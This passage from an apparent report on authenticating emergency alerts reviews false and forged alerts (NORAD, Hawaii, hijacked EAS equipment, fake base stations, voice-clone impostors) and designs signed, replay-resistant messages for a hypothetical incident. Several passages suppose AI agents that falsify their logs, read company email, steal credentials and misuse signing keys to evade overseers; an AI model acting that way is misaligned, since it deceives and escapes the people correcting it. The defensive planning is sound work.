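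NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, watches for missile attacks on North America. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the alarm to test data that staff had inadvertently fed into the live warning computers. The Archive says the data came from attack-simulation software then under test, although newspapers reported at the time that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape.

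Ten fighter aircraft took off and missile bases went on low-level alert. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the alarm ended after six minutes because satellite data had still not confirmed an attack. Satellite data could show that the alarm was false because the missiles existed only in NORAD's computers.

The 1980 alarms came from messages that NORAD regularly sent to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, usually with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 and 6 June, a faulty chip in a communications computer replaced zeros with other numbers, and the command posts received what looked like warnings of a mass attack.

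A military briefing published by the National Security Archive records that different command posts showed different numbers of missiles at different times. This helped reveal the fault, because a real attack should have looked much the same to all of them. NORAD could also detect the fault by checking radar and satellite data before it reached the chip, which sat between the sensors and the command posts. After these alarms, Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, was to wait for NORAD's statement of confidence in a warning, or for data directly from the sensors, before readying its forces.

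The checks prevented retaliation, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 still set off alert measures among bomber and missile crews, and that the Soviet leadership complained about the first. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that "human safeguards" would contain them. Some alarms came from sensors that were working properly. In March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch appeared to be on a path towards the United States. GAO's auditors thought such cases could recur, but considered the November and June failures preventable.

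### Keeping tests away from live use

In Hawaii and at NORAD, tests were not kept separate enough from real alerts. Drills should therefore run on a system that cannot reach real recipients and that has its own log-in and a different appearance. After 1979, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million. This was a better investment than repairing a single fault because, according to NORAD's commander, the precise failure could not be reproduced (UPI, 2019). Drill scripts should also be distinct from real alerts. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC advised agencies to drop "This is not a drill" from exercises and to limit who may write or change a drill message.

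However, a closed drill cannot show whether a message will reach anyone. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FEMA's testimony at the same hearing, Johnson (2018) described an authority in California that tried to send an alert during the wildfires of October 2017 and found that its access did not work. Nobody had tested the access since a recent update. An organisation therefore has to send some tests over the live channel, and should use a format that no single fault can turn into a warning. NORAD switched to ordinary communications test messages after the 1980 alarms. An AI developer practising with a cloud provider could use a message type that the provider's systems will never accept as an instruction to stop machines.

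### Checking the audience

The Los Angeles alert went to everyone in the county when the system lacked the information to target a smaller area. An alerting system should treat a missing target as an error and refuse to send until somebody supplies one. It should also show the sender the target that the delivery system has received, because the county's staff had no reason to doubt the area they had entered. A notice saying "This message will reach 10 million people" would have been hard to overlook. NORAD added a similar check in 1980, a display of the messages actually going out to the other command posts.

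In an AI incident the target may be a list of companies or accounts. A warning that names the affected accounts is more useful than one telling every customer to be careful, and a customer who receives it by mistake can see that it doesn't apply to them.

### A correction as fast as the alert

Each type of alert should have a matching, pre-written correction that goes to the same recipients over the same systems. The FCC recommended using the same systems because Hawaii's first public correction appeared only on social media, where many people who had received the alert would not have been looking. Anyone authorised to send the alert should be able to send the correction without further permission. Hawaii's experience also suggests that a colleague should be able to send it, since the person who has just made the mistake may be unable to.

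A correction needs a digital signature as much as an alert does. Otherwise an attacker, or an agent with access to the company's email, could follow a genuine warning with "false alarm, please ignore". The sender should prepare the wording beforehand but sign it only when sending it, because anyone who stole signed corrections could use them to cancel real alerts. The signed text should include the number of the alert it withdraws, so that nobody can reuse it against a later one.

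Recipients also need to know what to undo. A hospital supplier that has cancelled passwords and switched to manual deliveries cannot tell from the words "false alarm" whether the old passwords are safe to restore. The sender may not be sure either. Hawaii's staff knew within a minute or two that there was no missile, but an AI developer that doubts its own warning may need hours to establish what its agents did. It should have a second prepared message saying that the alert is in doubt and which precautions to keep in the meantime. Otherwise it would have to choose between silence and a retraction that may be wrong.

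### Would a second approver have helped?

After the missile alert, Hawaii immediately began requiring two people to send any alert or test. Hara found that some shifts had already required this for missile alerts, but others had not. McGinnis told the Senate that a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one person in the room believed the missile was real. That is persuasive for Hawaii, where the other officers had heard the word "exercise" and understood that it was a drill.

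It is less persuasive for the other cases. In Los Angeles, a colleague looking at the same screen would have seen the correct area and approved the message. In 1979, a room full of trained officers all saw the false missiles on their displays.

Adding officers reduces false alerts only up to a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an officer wrongly decides to send an alert on one occasion in a hundred, and that on one occasion in two hundred the screen is wrong in a way that would convince anybody. With one officer, a false alert goes out about 15 times in a thousand. If a second officer, who errs independently of the first, must also agree, this falls to about five in a thousand, nearly all of them caused by the screen. A third officer makes almost no difference, so the next improvement has to come from a second source of information.

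In Hawaii, the sender could have checked by calling back Pacific Command, which already knew there was no launch. Engineers at an AI developer who are worried about an agent's activity could compare its log with records from the cloud provider or the organisation it may have entered. Two engineers who read only the log would both be misled by any errors in it, including those the agent had put there deliberately, as some agents did during the attack on Hugging Face.

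Requiring a second approver also adds delay, and that person may be unavailable. Hawaii's day supervisor was out of position when the drill began. If the missile had been real and the rule had required that supervisor's signature, staff would have had to find the supervisor before sending the warning. If each of two named officers is available 95% of the time, independently of the other, both are available only about 90% of the time.

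Late warnings can be far more harmful than false ones. The Palisades and Eaton fires killed more than 30 people, and Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that an outside review attributed delayed evacuation warnings to a lack of resources and outdated alerting policies. This is a reason to be careful about requiring a second signature after a false alarm, when people tend to focus on the mistaken warning rather than the next necessary one, although it does not show that a second signature caused the delay in these fires.

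## How have emergency channels been forged or taken over?

The officials who sent the false alerts in Hawaii and Los Angeles were authorized to use their systems. A forger must instead exploit a machine that strangers can log in to, a receiver that acts on any correctly formed command, a phone that displays warnings without checking who sent them, or a person who trusts a familiar voice.

### Equipment that strangers could log in to

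On 11 February 2013, television viewers in several American states saw an emergency alert warning that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves". A law firm's bulletin, *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013), counts ten hijacked stations in five states, although other reports counted fewer. The stations belonged to the Emergency Alert System (EAS), which lets authorities interrupt radio and television programmes. Each station has a device that receives alerts and puts them on air, and the intruders logged in to some of these devices over the internet.

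An emergency communications official told reporters that the affected stations had kept the manufacturer's default passwords or had poor computer security, according to MPR News' *Hacked alert systems warn of zombies* (2013). A manufacturer of the devices said that other attempts in the same few days had failed because the passwords had been changed. eWeek's *Zombie Attack Warnings Broadcast After Emergency Alert System Hack* reports that FEMA's alert gateway was not affected. The forgers did not need to break into the gateway, because they could send false alerts by controlling only the last machine before the audience.

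The zombie hoax did little harm because it was implausible, but a forged warning about a chemical leak would have looked just as official. The FCC told stations to change their passwords, check their firewalls and make sure the intruders had not queued more alerts.

Many stations ignored this advice. Intruders later warned cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, of a "radiological hazard". In August 2022 FEMA warned that intruders could issue false alerts through certain devices that lacked the latest software. During a national test in October 2023, about 23% of the devices were still running outdated software or were too old to receive regular updates, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order that recounts these cases.

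In November 2025, hijackers replaced a Houston sports station's live American football commentary with racist messages. A power cut had damaged the station's transmission equipment the day before. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reports that staff restored normal programming within the hour. In Richmond, Virginia, hijackers took over a public radio station's backup audio signal. Stations may well secure their backup equipment less carefully than their everyday equipment, though two cases are weak evidence of this, and they are most likely to need the backup equipment in an emergency.

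KSL's *FCC says hackers hijack radio gear to send fake alerts, obscenities* reports that these hijackers took over the link that carries sound from the studio to the transmitter, and that some of them played the EAS tones along with obscene material. They did not have to touch the alert devices. The tones contain coded data that equipment at other stations can read. The FCC warned in 2019 that misusing the tones could therefore set off false alerts elsewhere and lock out real ones, and that people begin to ignore alerts after hearing too many false ones.

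The FCC's first response was another list of voluntary precautions. Less than a week earlier, it had repealed a ruling that required telecommunications carriers to adopt broad cybersecurity measures (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Best Practices for Defending Against Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). But the attacks on broadcasters continued into 2026, and in June the commission made the basic precautions compulsory. Stations must replace default passwords, install security updates promptly and restrict remote access to their equipment. The rules take effect on 29 September 2026, according to Lerman Senter's *New EAS Security Rules Take Effect Soon*. Carr said in a statement accompanying the order that the rules addressed the same weaknesses that had made the zombie alert possible more than thirteen years earlier (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026).

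The broadcasters' trade association wanted the FCC to contact the stations with outdated equipment rather than impose rules on everyone. The FCC replied that it could not inspect thousands of stations one by one. It also pointed out that stations relay alerts to one another, so a forged alert at one careless station could spread. It estimated that the new rules would cost no more than $26 million a year across some 25,800 broadcasters and cable and satellite operators, or about $1,000 each. The FCC's argument is stronger because it had already sent similar advice in 2013, 2020, 2022 and 2025.

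The new rules protect the equipment, but they don't require internet alerts to be digitally signed. A station must reject an internet alert with an invalid signature but may still broadcast one with no signature, so a forger could avoid the check by leaving the signature out. The FCC has proposed that stations reject unsigned alerts too.

### Sirens that obeyed any correct signal

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, all 156 outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas, began to sound, although there was no storm. They went on and off for more than an hour and a half, until city staff shut down the whole system.

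Officials at first called the event a hack, and later explained that the intruder had used a radio signal and had not entered the city's computers. The sirens checked whether a command was in the right form, but not whether it came from the city. The designers had in effect relied on nobody else knowing what a command looked like, which is a weak defence when commands are broadcast by radio and other people can receive them.

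Residents made about 4,400 calls to 911 during the night, and some callers waited as long as six minutes for an answer. People with emergencies had to wait behind callers asking about the sirens. The city also had no working sirens, during tornado season, until engineers restored them. Dallas then added encryption to the system. In 2018 Bastille, a security company, reported a similar weakness in San Francisco's sirens, and the manufacturer issued a fix.

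### Phones that display alerts from anyone

Mobile networks in the United States broadcast Wireless Emergency Alerts to every phone in a chosen area. In 2019, Lee, Lee and colleagues showed in *This is Your President Speaking* that phones on 4G networks would also display alerts from an impostor. They built a fake version of a base station, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network. They tested it on nine phones from five manufacturers inside a shielded box, so that no forged alert could reach the public. All nine displayed forged presidential alerts, the one type that users cannot switch off.

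The phones accepted these alerts because the mobile standard lets them display a warning before verifying that the network is genuine. *Securing the Wireless Emergency Alerts System*, a later version of the study, concludes that the standard's designers chose this deliberately. They gave up authentication so that a phone with no valid subscription, or one that cannot complete its log-in, could still show a tornado warning.

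To estimate how many people an attack could reach, the researchers measured an AT&T base station's signal around the University of Colorado's football stadium and simulated four portable false stations at its corners. In the simulation, the forged signal reached 49,300 of the 50,000 seats, and a phone in one of those seats had a 90% chance of displaying the alert. If every seat held one phone, about 44,000 phones would display it.

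That estimate assumes that all the phones are idle, but many spectators at a match would be sending messages or posting videos, and phones in use are harder to reach. The researchers also estimated the coverage of one weaker station inside a campus building, from signal strengths they measured there. With the same 90% success rate, it could reach idle phones across 26% of the floor area, but phones in use across only 18%. Nobody sent a forged alert to a real crowd, so the study did not measure how many people would believe it or run for the exits.

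Lee and colleagues told government agencies, mobile networks, standards bodies and phone manufacturers about the gap in January 2019, before publishing, but it was still open seven years later. In *From Spoofing to Trust*, Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026) tested four phones and a tablet on a laboratory 5G network, and all five displayed forged alerts. The researchers also copied the wording of a real Saudi test alert, in Arabic and English, and added a link that users could tap, which a forger could use to steal passwords.

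One proposed defence is for a phone to check whether neighbouring base stations are broadcasting the same alert. In tests, a phone with no other station in range marked the alert as unverified. A phone could also mark a genuine alert as unverified after a storm had knocked out most of the towers, when people would need it most.

American regulators have decided not to act for now. TV Technology's *FCC Proposes New Security Rules for Emergency Alerts* describes a 2022 proposal that networks send phones enough information to display only valid alerts. The FCC dropped the proposal in June 2026, explaining that nobody had reported a successful attack of this kind on American phone alerts and that no commenter had supported a rule against false base stations. It left the problem to 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile standards, but noted that 3GPP had published nothing further on it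 since a 2023 study of possible solutions.

The lack of reported attacks suggests that forgers have found easier methods or have had little to gain from this one. It is weaker evidence that they lack the means, since criminals already use portable false base stations to send fraudulent text messages in cities.

### Voices and faces that anyone can copy

In June 2025 somebody posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and used it to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The display name, "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", looked like an official email address, but Signal users can choose any name they like. According to a State Department cable of 3 July, reported by the Washington Post, the impostor used AI to generate voice and text messages and left voicemails for at least two of the targets.

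US officials said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The State Department warned its diplomats. The case is mainly evidence that an impostor now needs very little to make such an attempt.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impostors built up some trust, then suggested moving to another messaging service and sent a link that gave them access to the target's account. Any account they took over also gave them a list of contacts who trusted its owner. In December the FBI said that the activity went back to 2023 and that the impostors had also posed as White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress.

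In early 2024, fraudsters used a fake video call to steal about $25 million from the engineering company Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues, but all of them were fakes. The call reassured the employee, who transferred the money. The employee was right to want a second check, but the call couldn't provide one because the fraudsters controlled it too.

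Recognising a voice or face used to be reasonable authentication because only one person could easily produce it. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, and senior officials and executives have hours of public recordings. Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Those listeners knew they were taking part in a test. A duty officer who answers a bad line at 02:00 and hears the chief executive demanding action has less reason to be suspicious and less time to think.

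Asking about shared work does not help much if the impostor has read the company's email, as an AI agent with access to the company's systems may have done. The recipient needs evidence that the impostor cannot copy or look up, such as reaching the supposed sender by calling a number already on file.

The same technology makes genuine callers less convincing, because staff who have learned to distrust familiar voices may hang up on the real chief executive.

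### A private conversation with the wrong person in it

In March 2025 Mike Waltz, the US national security adviser, set up a Signal group in which senior officials discussed air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. He accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*. Before the strikes began, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted their timing in the group. Goldberg left the group after the strikes and made the mistake public on 24 March.

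Signal's encryption kept outsiders from reading the messages throughout, but Goldberg could read them because he was a member of the group. According to the *Guardian*, a White House review found that Waltz's phone had stored Goldberg's number under the name of a government spokesman, so Waltz probably believed he was adding a colleague. The other members could see an account with the initials "JG", but none of them asked in the group who it was.

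The strikes went ahead, and Goldberg held back the operational details at first. Someone less scrupulous could have warned the Houthis. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in December 2025 that Hegseth's messages had created a risk to the mission and to American pilots.

Responders to an AI incident could make the same mistake. An engineer who has to get two cloud providers, a hospital supplier and a government agency on one call in the middle of the night will probably start with the contacts in their phone. Most people on the call will never have met, so each may assume an unfamiliar name belongs to one of the other organisations. Even a correct member list is not enough if an agent has access to one member's account, as happened at Hugging Face, because the agent can then read everything without appearing on the list.

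### What a forger could gain in an AI incident

The simplest forgery would be an order to shut something down. A forger posing as an AI developer's duty officer could ask a cloud provider to stop the developer's machines, putting hospitals or pharmacies out of service without breaking into anything. An extortionist, a hostile state or an unscrupulous competitor might want that. Forged orders become more useful to them as providers obey genuine orders more quickly.

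OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for pausing an activity after a severe alert carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because anyone who can produce a convincing alert can interrupt OpenAI's work. That risk is acceptable for an internal test, where a needless pause wastes some computing time, but the limit would be a poor rule for a system that dispenses medicines.

Forged alerts are more dangerous when systems respond automatically, because no person has a chance to become suspicious. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025), a case study of Tesla vehicles, warns that a car's communications unit may process a forged emergency alert without showing it to the driver, which could disrupt services or activate safety functions. The warning describes a possibility rather than an attack on a car in use, but the same risk would apply to a data centre that automatically stopped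 machines when it received a shutdown message.

A false all-clear could be more dangerous than a needless shutdown. When a system stops, its users complain within minutes, and staff start looking for the cause. If a forged message told the hospital supplier that the danger had passed, the supplier might restore the old passwords and resume automatic deliveries, and nothing would look wrong. The agents could then keep using the access they had before. Tired people hoping for good news are also likely to check an all-clear less carefully than they checked the original warning.

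A forger could also waste responders' time. In Dallas, false sirens kept emergency operators busy with callers who were in no danger. In an AI incident, a forged report that the agents were running at one cloud provider could send the few engineers who understand them to search that provider's records while the agents worked undisturbed at another. The forger would not have to impersonate anyone important, because an AI system could write hundreds of different reports from supposed customers, each plausible enough to need an answer.

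Repeated forgeries would make people less likely to believe later genuine warnings. A supplier's night operator who had dealt with two hoaxes that evening would have good reason to hang up on a third caller, even if that caller was the developer's engineer with a real list of stolen passwords.

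## How can a recipient tell that a message is genuine?

A night operator at a hospital supplier cannot rely on a caller's voice or knowledge of the company to tell whether a message is genuine. A digital signature is better evidence, as long as the sender's company and the supplier have both prepared to use one before the emergency.

### What a digital signature proves

The sender's software creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. The sender keeps one secret and gives the other, the public key, to everyone who may need to check a message. To sign a text, the software first reduces it to a fixed-length number called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. It then combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature.

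A small example using RSA, a method from the 1970s, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of the message is 5. The sender raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The recipient raises 14 to the power 3, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the same as the hash. If an intruder had changed the message so that its hash was 6, the two numbers would not match. A forger who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret key, so real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody has publicly split.

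A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this text. It does not show when they signed it, whom they meant it for, or whether they still stand by it.

### Stopping an old message from working twice

An intruder who cannot forge a signature can still record a signed message and resend it later, which engineers call a replay. Suppose the developer's agents had got into the supplier's accounts in an earlier incident, in May, and the developer had closed that incident with a signed message telling the supplier to restore its old passwords. Anyone who had kept a copy of that message could resend it during the new incident, and the signature would still be valid.

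In October 2014 *The Bobby Bones Show*, a syndicated American radio programme, accidentally replayed an alert when it broadcast a recording of the 2011 national alert test. The recording included the coded tones, and equipment at other broadcasters and cable companies passed the alert on to audiences in several states. The tones encode the day of the year and the time, but not the year. The programme's owner, iHeartMedia, paid a $1 million penalty.

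The sender can prevent replays by adding a few details to the text before signing it. An incident number ties the message to one event, so an all-clear from May cannot close a later incident. The time of sending and an expiry time restrict how long a copy can be used. A sequence number lets the recipient recognise a second copy of message 4 and put messages 4 and 5 in the right order, which matters if one reports that the agents are running and the other that they have stopped. The names of the sender and the recipient prevent an intruder from passing off one company's alert as an alert to another. All these details must be inside the signed text, because an intruder could change anything outside it without the recipient noticing.

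The expiry time is a compromise. If alerts expire after an hour and the supplier's email is down for two, a genuine alert will arrive too late to pass the check. The recipient should call the sender about such a message rather than discard it. The check also depends on the recipient's clock, which an agent with administrator access could set back.

Sequence numbers also reveal some missing messages. If the supplier receives message 3 but never saw message 2, an intruder may have deleted message 2. However, deleting the latest message leaves no gap in the sequence. During an incident, the developer should send a short signed update at fixed times, perhaps every half hour, even if it has no news. The supplier would then soon notice if somebody cut the channel.

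### Exchanging keys before the crisis

A public key is not secret, but the recipient has to know whose it is. If an impostor can persuade the supplier to store the impostor's public key under the developer's name, every message the impostor forges will pass verification. A key that arrives with the emergency message is therefore no evidence that the message is genuine.

Two companies can exchange keys safely at a meeting. They can also email the keys and then compare the hashes by telephone, using phone numbers from a signed contract. This takes a few minutes for one pair of companies, but if 200 organisations each had to exchange keys with all the others, they would need 19,900 exchanges.

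The usual solution is a trusted body that checks each organisation once and signs a directory of their public keys. Each member then needs to verify only the directory's key, so the supplier can check a message even from a developer it has never dealt with. Websites use a similar arrangement, in which companies called certificate authorities vouch for each site's key.

Anyone who steals the trusted body's signing key can add fake members. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) links to a separate warning that somebody had compromised the private keys of eight subordinate certificate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company. Adding or removing members would rarely be urgent, so the keeper of an emergency directory should lock its signing key away and use it only for those changes.

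New York's register of AI developers' contacts would need to include keys before it could serve this purpose.

### Cancelling a stolen key

If a thief obtains the duty officer's secret key, the thief's messages will pass the mathematical check until recipients stop accepting that key. The developer therefore has to revoke the key by sending a notice that it is no longer trusted. The developer should sign the notice with a separate recovery key, kept in a safe and used only to cancel keys and introduce new ones. If the duty officer's key could introduce its own successor, the thief could use it to introduce a key of their own before the developer replaced it.

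A notice that a key has been revoked also has to reach the recipients. Many web browsers have accepted a site's certificate when they could not reach the server that lists revoked ones, because refusing would have cut users off from large numbers of sites whenever that server failed. An attacker who can block the lookup can therefore keep using a stolen key. Recipients of an emergency message also have to decide whether to trust a key they cannot check, at a time when networks are more likely to be failing. One remedy is to make keys expire after a week, so that a stolen key soon stops working even if the notice never arrives. But somebody then has to issue new keys every week, and one missed renewal could leave the developer unable to sign anything during an incident.

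The theft of a signing key also casts doubt on messages dated before the theft, because the thief can put any date in a message before signing it. The recipient's own record of when each message arrived is better evidence than the date in the message, since the thief would have to break into the recipient's systems to change that record.

### Keeping the key away from the agents

If the secret key is a file on the duty officer's laptop, an agent that controls the laptop can copy the file and sign messages from anywhere. A hardware token prevents this because it is a small device that creates the key and signs messages inside its own chip, and the key never leaves the chip. A thief would have to take the device, and the officer would probably notice it was gone.

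An agent on the laptop could still send the token a message of its own to sign. The token should therefore require the officer to press a button, and should show the text on a screen that the laptop doesn't control. Otherwise the laptop could display an alert while it passed an all-clear to the token. Emergency messages should be kept short because the token's screen may be small. The officer should also have a spare computer that never joins the company network, because the ordinary laptop may be part of the incident.

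### American public alerts are signed for only part of their journey

An American agency that wants to send public alerts makes an agreement with FEMA and receives a digital certificate. When an official writes an alert, software puts it into a standard format called the Common Alerting Protocol. This has fields for an identifier, the sender, the sending and expiry times, and whether the alert is real, an exercise or a test. A cancellation must name the alert it cancels. The software signs the message and sends it to FEMA's gateway, which checks the signature and whether the agency may issue that type of alert for that area.

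Broadcasters receive the alert from the gateway over the internet. They also receive alerts by an older route, in which their equipment decodes a burst of tones in another station's broadcast. The tones give the type of sender, the event, the places affected, the duration, the time and an eight-character name for the station. They include no signature, so anyone who can broadcast the right tones can use any station's name.

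Broadcasters have good reason to keep the older, unsigned route, because it works when the internet does not. But forgers can use it too, as hijackers did when they played alert tones on captured radio links. A hospital supplier that acted on ordinary emails as readily as signed alerts would be open to the same kind of forgery. It should treat an unsigned emergency message as a tip to investigate, and confirm it some other way before doing anything disruptive or expensive.

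### The 02:00 alert, check by check

In the hypothetical case of the agents that hold a hospital supplier's credentials, the developer's duty officer might send this:

```
STATUS     Real (not an exercise)
TYPE       Alert
FROM       Example AI, duty officer, key EA-7
TO         Example Medical Supply, night desk
INCIDENT   EA-2027-03
MESSAGE    1
SENT       14 January 2027, 02:14 UTC
EXPIRES    14 January 2027, 03:14 UTC
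TEXT       Our AI agents hold working passwords for your
           accounts ORD-3 and ORD-9. We do not know whether
           they have used them. We advise you to cancel both
           now. Call us on the number on your printed card.
           Do not discuss this by email.
SIGNATURE  7c1e 90b4 ... (several thousand more characters)
```

A signature does not hide the text, so the officer's software also encrypts the message for the supplier. When it arrives, the supplier's software decrypts it and makes these checks:

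1. It looks up key EA-7 in the directory that the supplier stored months ago, and ignores any key attached to the message.
2. It calculates the hash of the text and checks the signature. If an intruder had changed ORD-9 to ORD-8, the check would fail.
3. It looks for EA-7 in the latest list of cancelled keys and shows the operator the list's age. Tonight's list dates from 18:00, so it would not include a theft reported since then.
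4. It checks what the holder of EA-7 may send. The directory allows alerts but not orders, so the software would reject an order signed with the same key.
5. It confirms that the message is for this company and is not an exercise.
6. It compares the times with its own clock, which reads 02:16. The alert is two minutes old and has not expired.
7. It searches for earlier messages about incident EA-2027-03 and finds none, as it should for message 1. If another copy arrives at 02:40, the software will mark it as a duplicate.

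All this takes less than a second. The operator then calls the number on the printed card, which may take several minutes. The operator can cancel two passwords before getting an answer, because that does little harm if the alert is wrong. Switching every hospital to manual deliveries would have to wait for the answer, because a mistake there would do more harm.

### How many people should have to sign?

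A single stolen key is enough to forge the alert above. Threshold approval makes forgery harder by requiring signatures from at least k of n named key holders. Suppose that a thief has each holder's key with probability 5%, that each holder is unreachable with probability 10%, and that all these events are independent. Under a two-of-three rule, a forger needs exactly two of the keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

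3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%

An honest sender fails when at least two of the three holders are unreachable:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

The same method gives the results for other rules.

| Signatures required | A forger has enough keys | An honest sender cannot send |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 2.8% |
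| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |

Requiring all three signatures nearly eliminates forgery but would block more than one genuine message in four. Accepting any one of the three almost guarantees that somebody can send, but gives a thief three keys to try for. Requiring two of three is better than relying on a single holder, both for preventing forgery and for getting genuine messages out. Three of five is better still, although the company must equip and train two more people, and wake three signers instead of two.

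The number of signatures to require depends on the message. One of three is sensible for an alert about two passwords, but two of three is safer for an order to shut down a cloud customer's machines.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each key is exposed independently of the others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder has taken over the software that manages all the company's tokens, exposing every key at once, and that each key's total risk of exposure is still 5%. A forger's chance of success then doubles to about 1.5% under the two-of-three rule, and rises from 0.01% to about 1% under the all-three rule. If the keys were only ever exposed all together, every rule in the table would give a forger the same 5% chance.

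Thieves exploited this kind of dependence in February 2025, when they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The exchange required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves altered the web page on which the approvers reviewed the transfer, so each approver saw a routine payment but signed a different one. This worked without stealing the approvers' keys. Key holders should therefore use different devices and networks, and at least one should read the text on a screen not connected to the others.

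A single cause can also make several key holders unreachable at once. A telephone outage can cut off every holder in the same city, and an agent that locks staff accounts can stop the honest holders from responding while it uses a stolen key. The 10% figure is an average over the day. If each holder is unreachable 30% of the time at 02:00, a two-of-three rule would block about 22% of genuine messages at that hour.

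The recipient's software can apply a threshold by counting valid signatures from different people. In other schemes, the holders jointly produce one signature, and no device ever has the whole secret key. The recipient then has only one signature to check, but many of these schemes hide which holders took part, which investigators would want to know afterwards.

### When the software is unavailable

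If the supplier's checking software is down or under suspicion, people have to authenticate each other with telephones, paper and memory.

The simplest method is to hang up and call back on a number already on file. This defeats a caller who has faked the number on the display. But the number on file may be out of date, or an attacker may have persuaded the phone company to move it to another phone. In Britain, fraudsters used to exploit landlines that stayed connected until the original caller hung up, so victims who thought they were calling their bank were still talking to the fraudster. Calling back from a different phone avoids this. If the developer's telephones run over its office network, an agent inside the network may be able to redirect or listen to the call, so the card should list at least one number that doesn't depend on that network.

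Printed challenge cards give stronger evidence. Both companies hold the same card, with numbered rows of random codes. The operator asks for row 14, the engineer reads out "52907", and both cross the row off so that nobody who overheard the code can reuse it. An impostor guessing a five-digit code has a one in 100,000 chance of being right. Governments have applied the same single-use principle to whole messages, as with the one-time keys of the Moscow–Washington link.

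Cards can be lost or photographed, and an impostor may also pass a challenge without one. The impostor telephones the supplier posing as the developer, while an accomplice telephones the developer posing as the supplier. When the supplier asks for row 14, the accomplice asks the developer for the same row and passes the answer to the impostor, who reads it out. Staff can prevent this by answering challenges only on calls they have made themselves. They also have to keep the cards up to date and where the night shift can find them, which may be harder than using them.

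A code word is quicker and needs no card, but anyone who hears it can reuse it. When dozens of people share it, it is also likely to leak into an email or the automatic transcript of a practice call, where an AI agent that can search the company's files could find it. A code word is best used for a single incident and agreed on a call that the parties have already authenticated by other means.

Many responders will rely on people they know. Personal acquaintance is useful as an extra check or for finding the right person, but it is a poor reason to skip the call-back. Someone may notice that a colleague is using odd phrases or asking for something out of character, but an impostor with a cloned voice and access to the company's email may pass this test too. Staff also change jobs, and the one person at the supplier who knows somebody at the developer may be on holiday.

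An impostor can try to get around all these methods by rushing the operator. The caller will say that patients will die while the operator looks for a card, and in a real emergency that could be true. The supplier should decide beforehand that no caller, including its own chief executive, may waive the check, and that it will not punish an operator for hanging up to make it. The operator can also start with steps that would be safe even if the caller were lying, such as looking for unusual activity on the two accounts. If the supplier can finish the check in two minutes, it will rarely have to choose between risking a forged message and responding late.

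### What the checks cannot show

A genuine alert can still be wrong, as Hawaii's was. The 02:00 alert would pass every authentication check even if the developer's agents had falsified the log that the engineer read. A useful alert therefore includes details that the recipient can check. In this case, the supplier can look for confirmation in its own records for ORD-3 and ORD-9.

Authentication also doesn't show that the sender is acting freely. Somebody may be threatening the duty officer, or a manager may have ordered the officer to send an all-clear they don't believe. Alarm companies deal with threats by giving customers a second code word, which they can use to call for help without alerting an intruder. Key holders could have a similar word or a second PIN for their tokens. But frightened people may forget the word or PIN, and an intruder who has read the instructions will know what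 to ask for.

A third limit, and the most important in an AI incident, is that the recipient's software cannot distinguish an agent's message from the duty officer's if the agent has valid credentials or can obtain a valid signature. An agent that controls the officer's laptop can obtain one if the officer approves a message without reading it on the token's own screen. An agent that the company has authorised to send routine notices already has working credentials. The company should therefore not give agents any key that recipients accept for emergency alerts or all-clears. An automated monitor that sends warnings should have its own key, which the directory marks as automated.

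A recipient who suspects that the sender's systems are compromised should ask to speak to a second key holder in another place and on another device. An intruder would then have to deceive or control both people, although this check does not prove that either of them is right.

### Do the cryptography results of 2026 affect the choice?

Most digital signatures in use, including RSA and the much shorter ECDSA signatures, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST has published standards for replacements. The main one, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA is an alternative that produces larger signatures but relies only on hashes.

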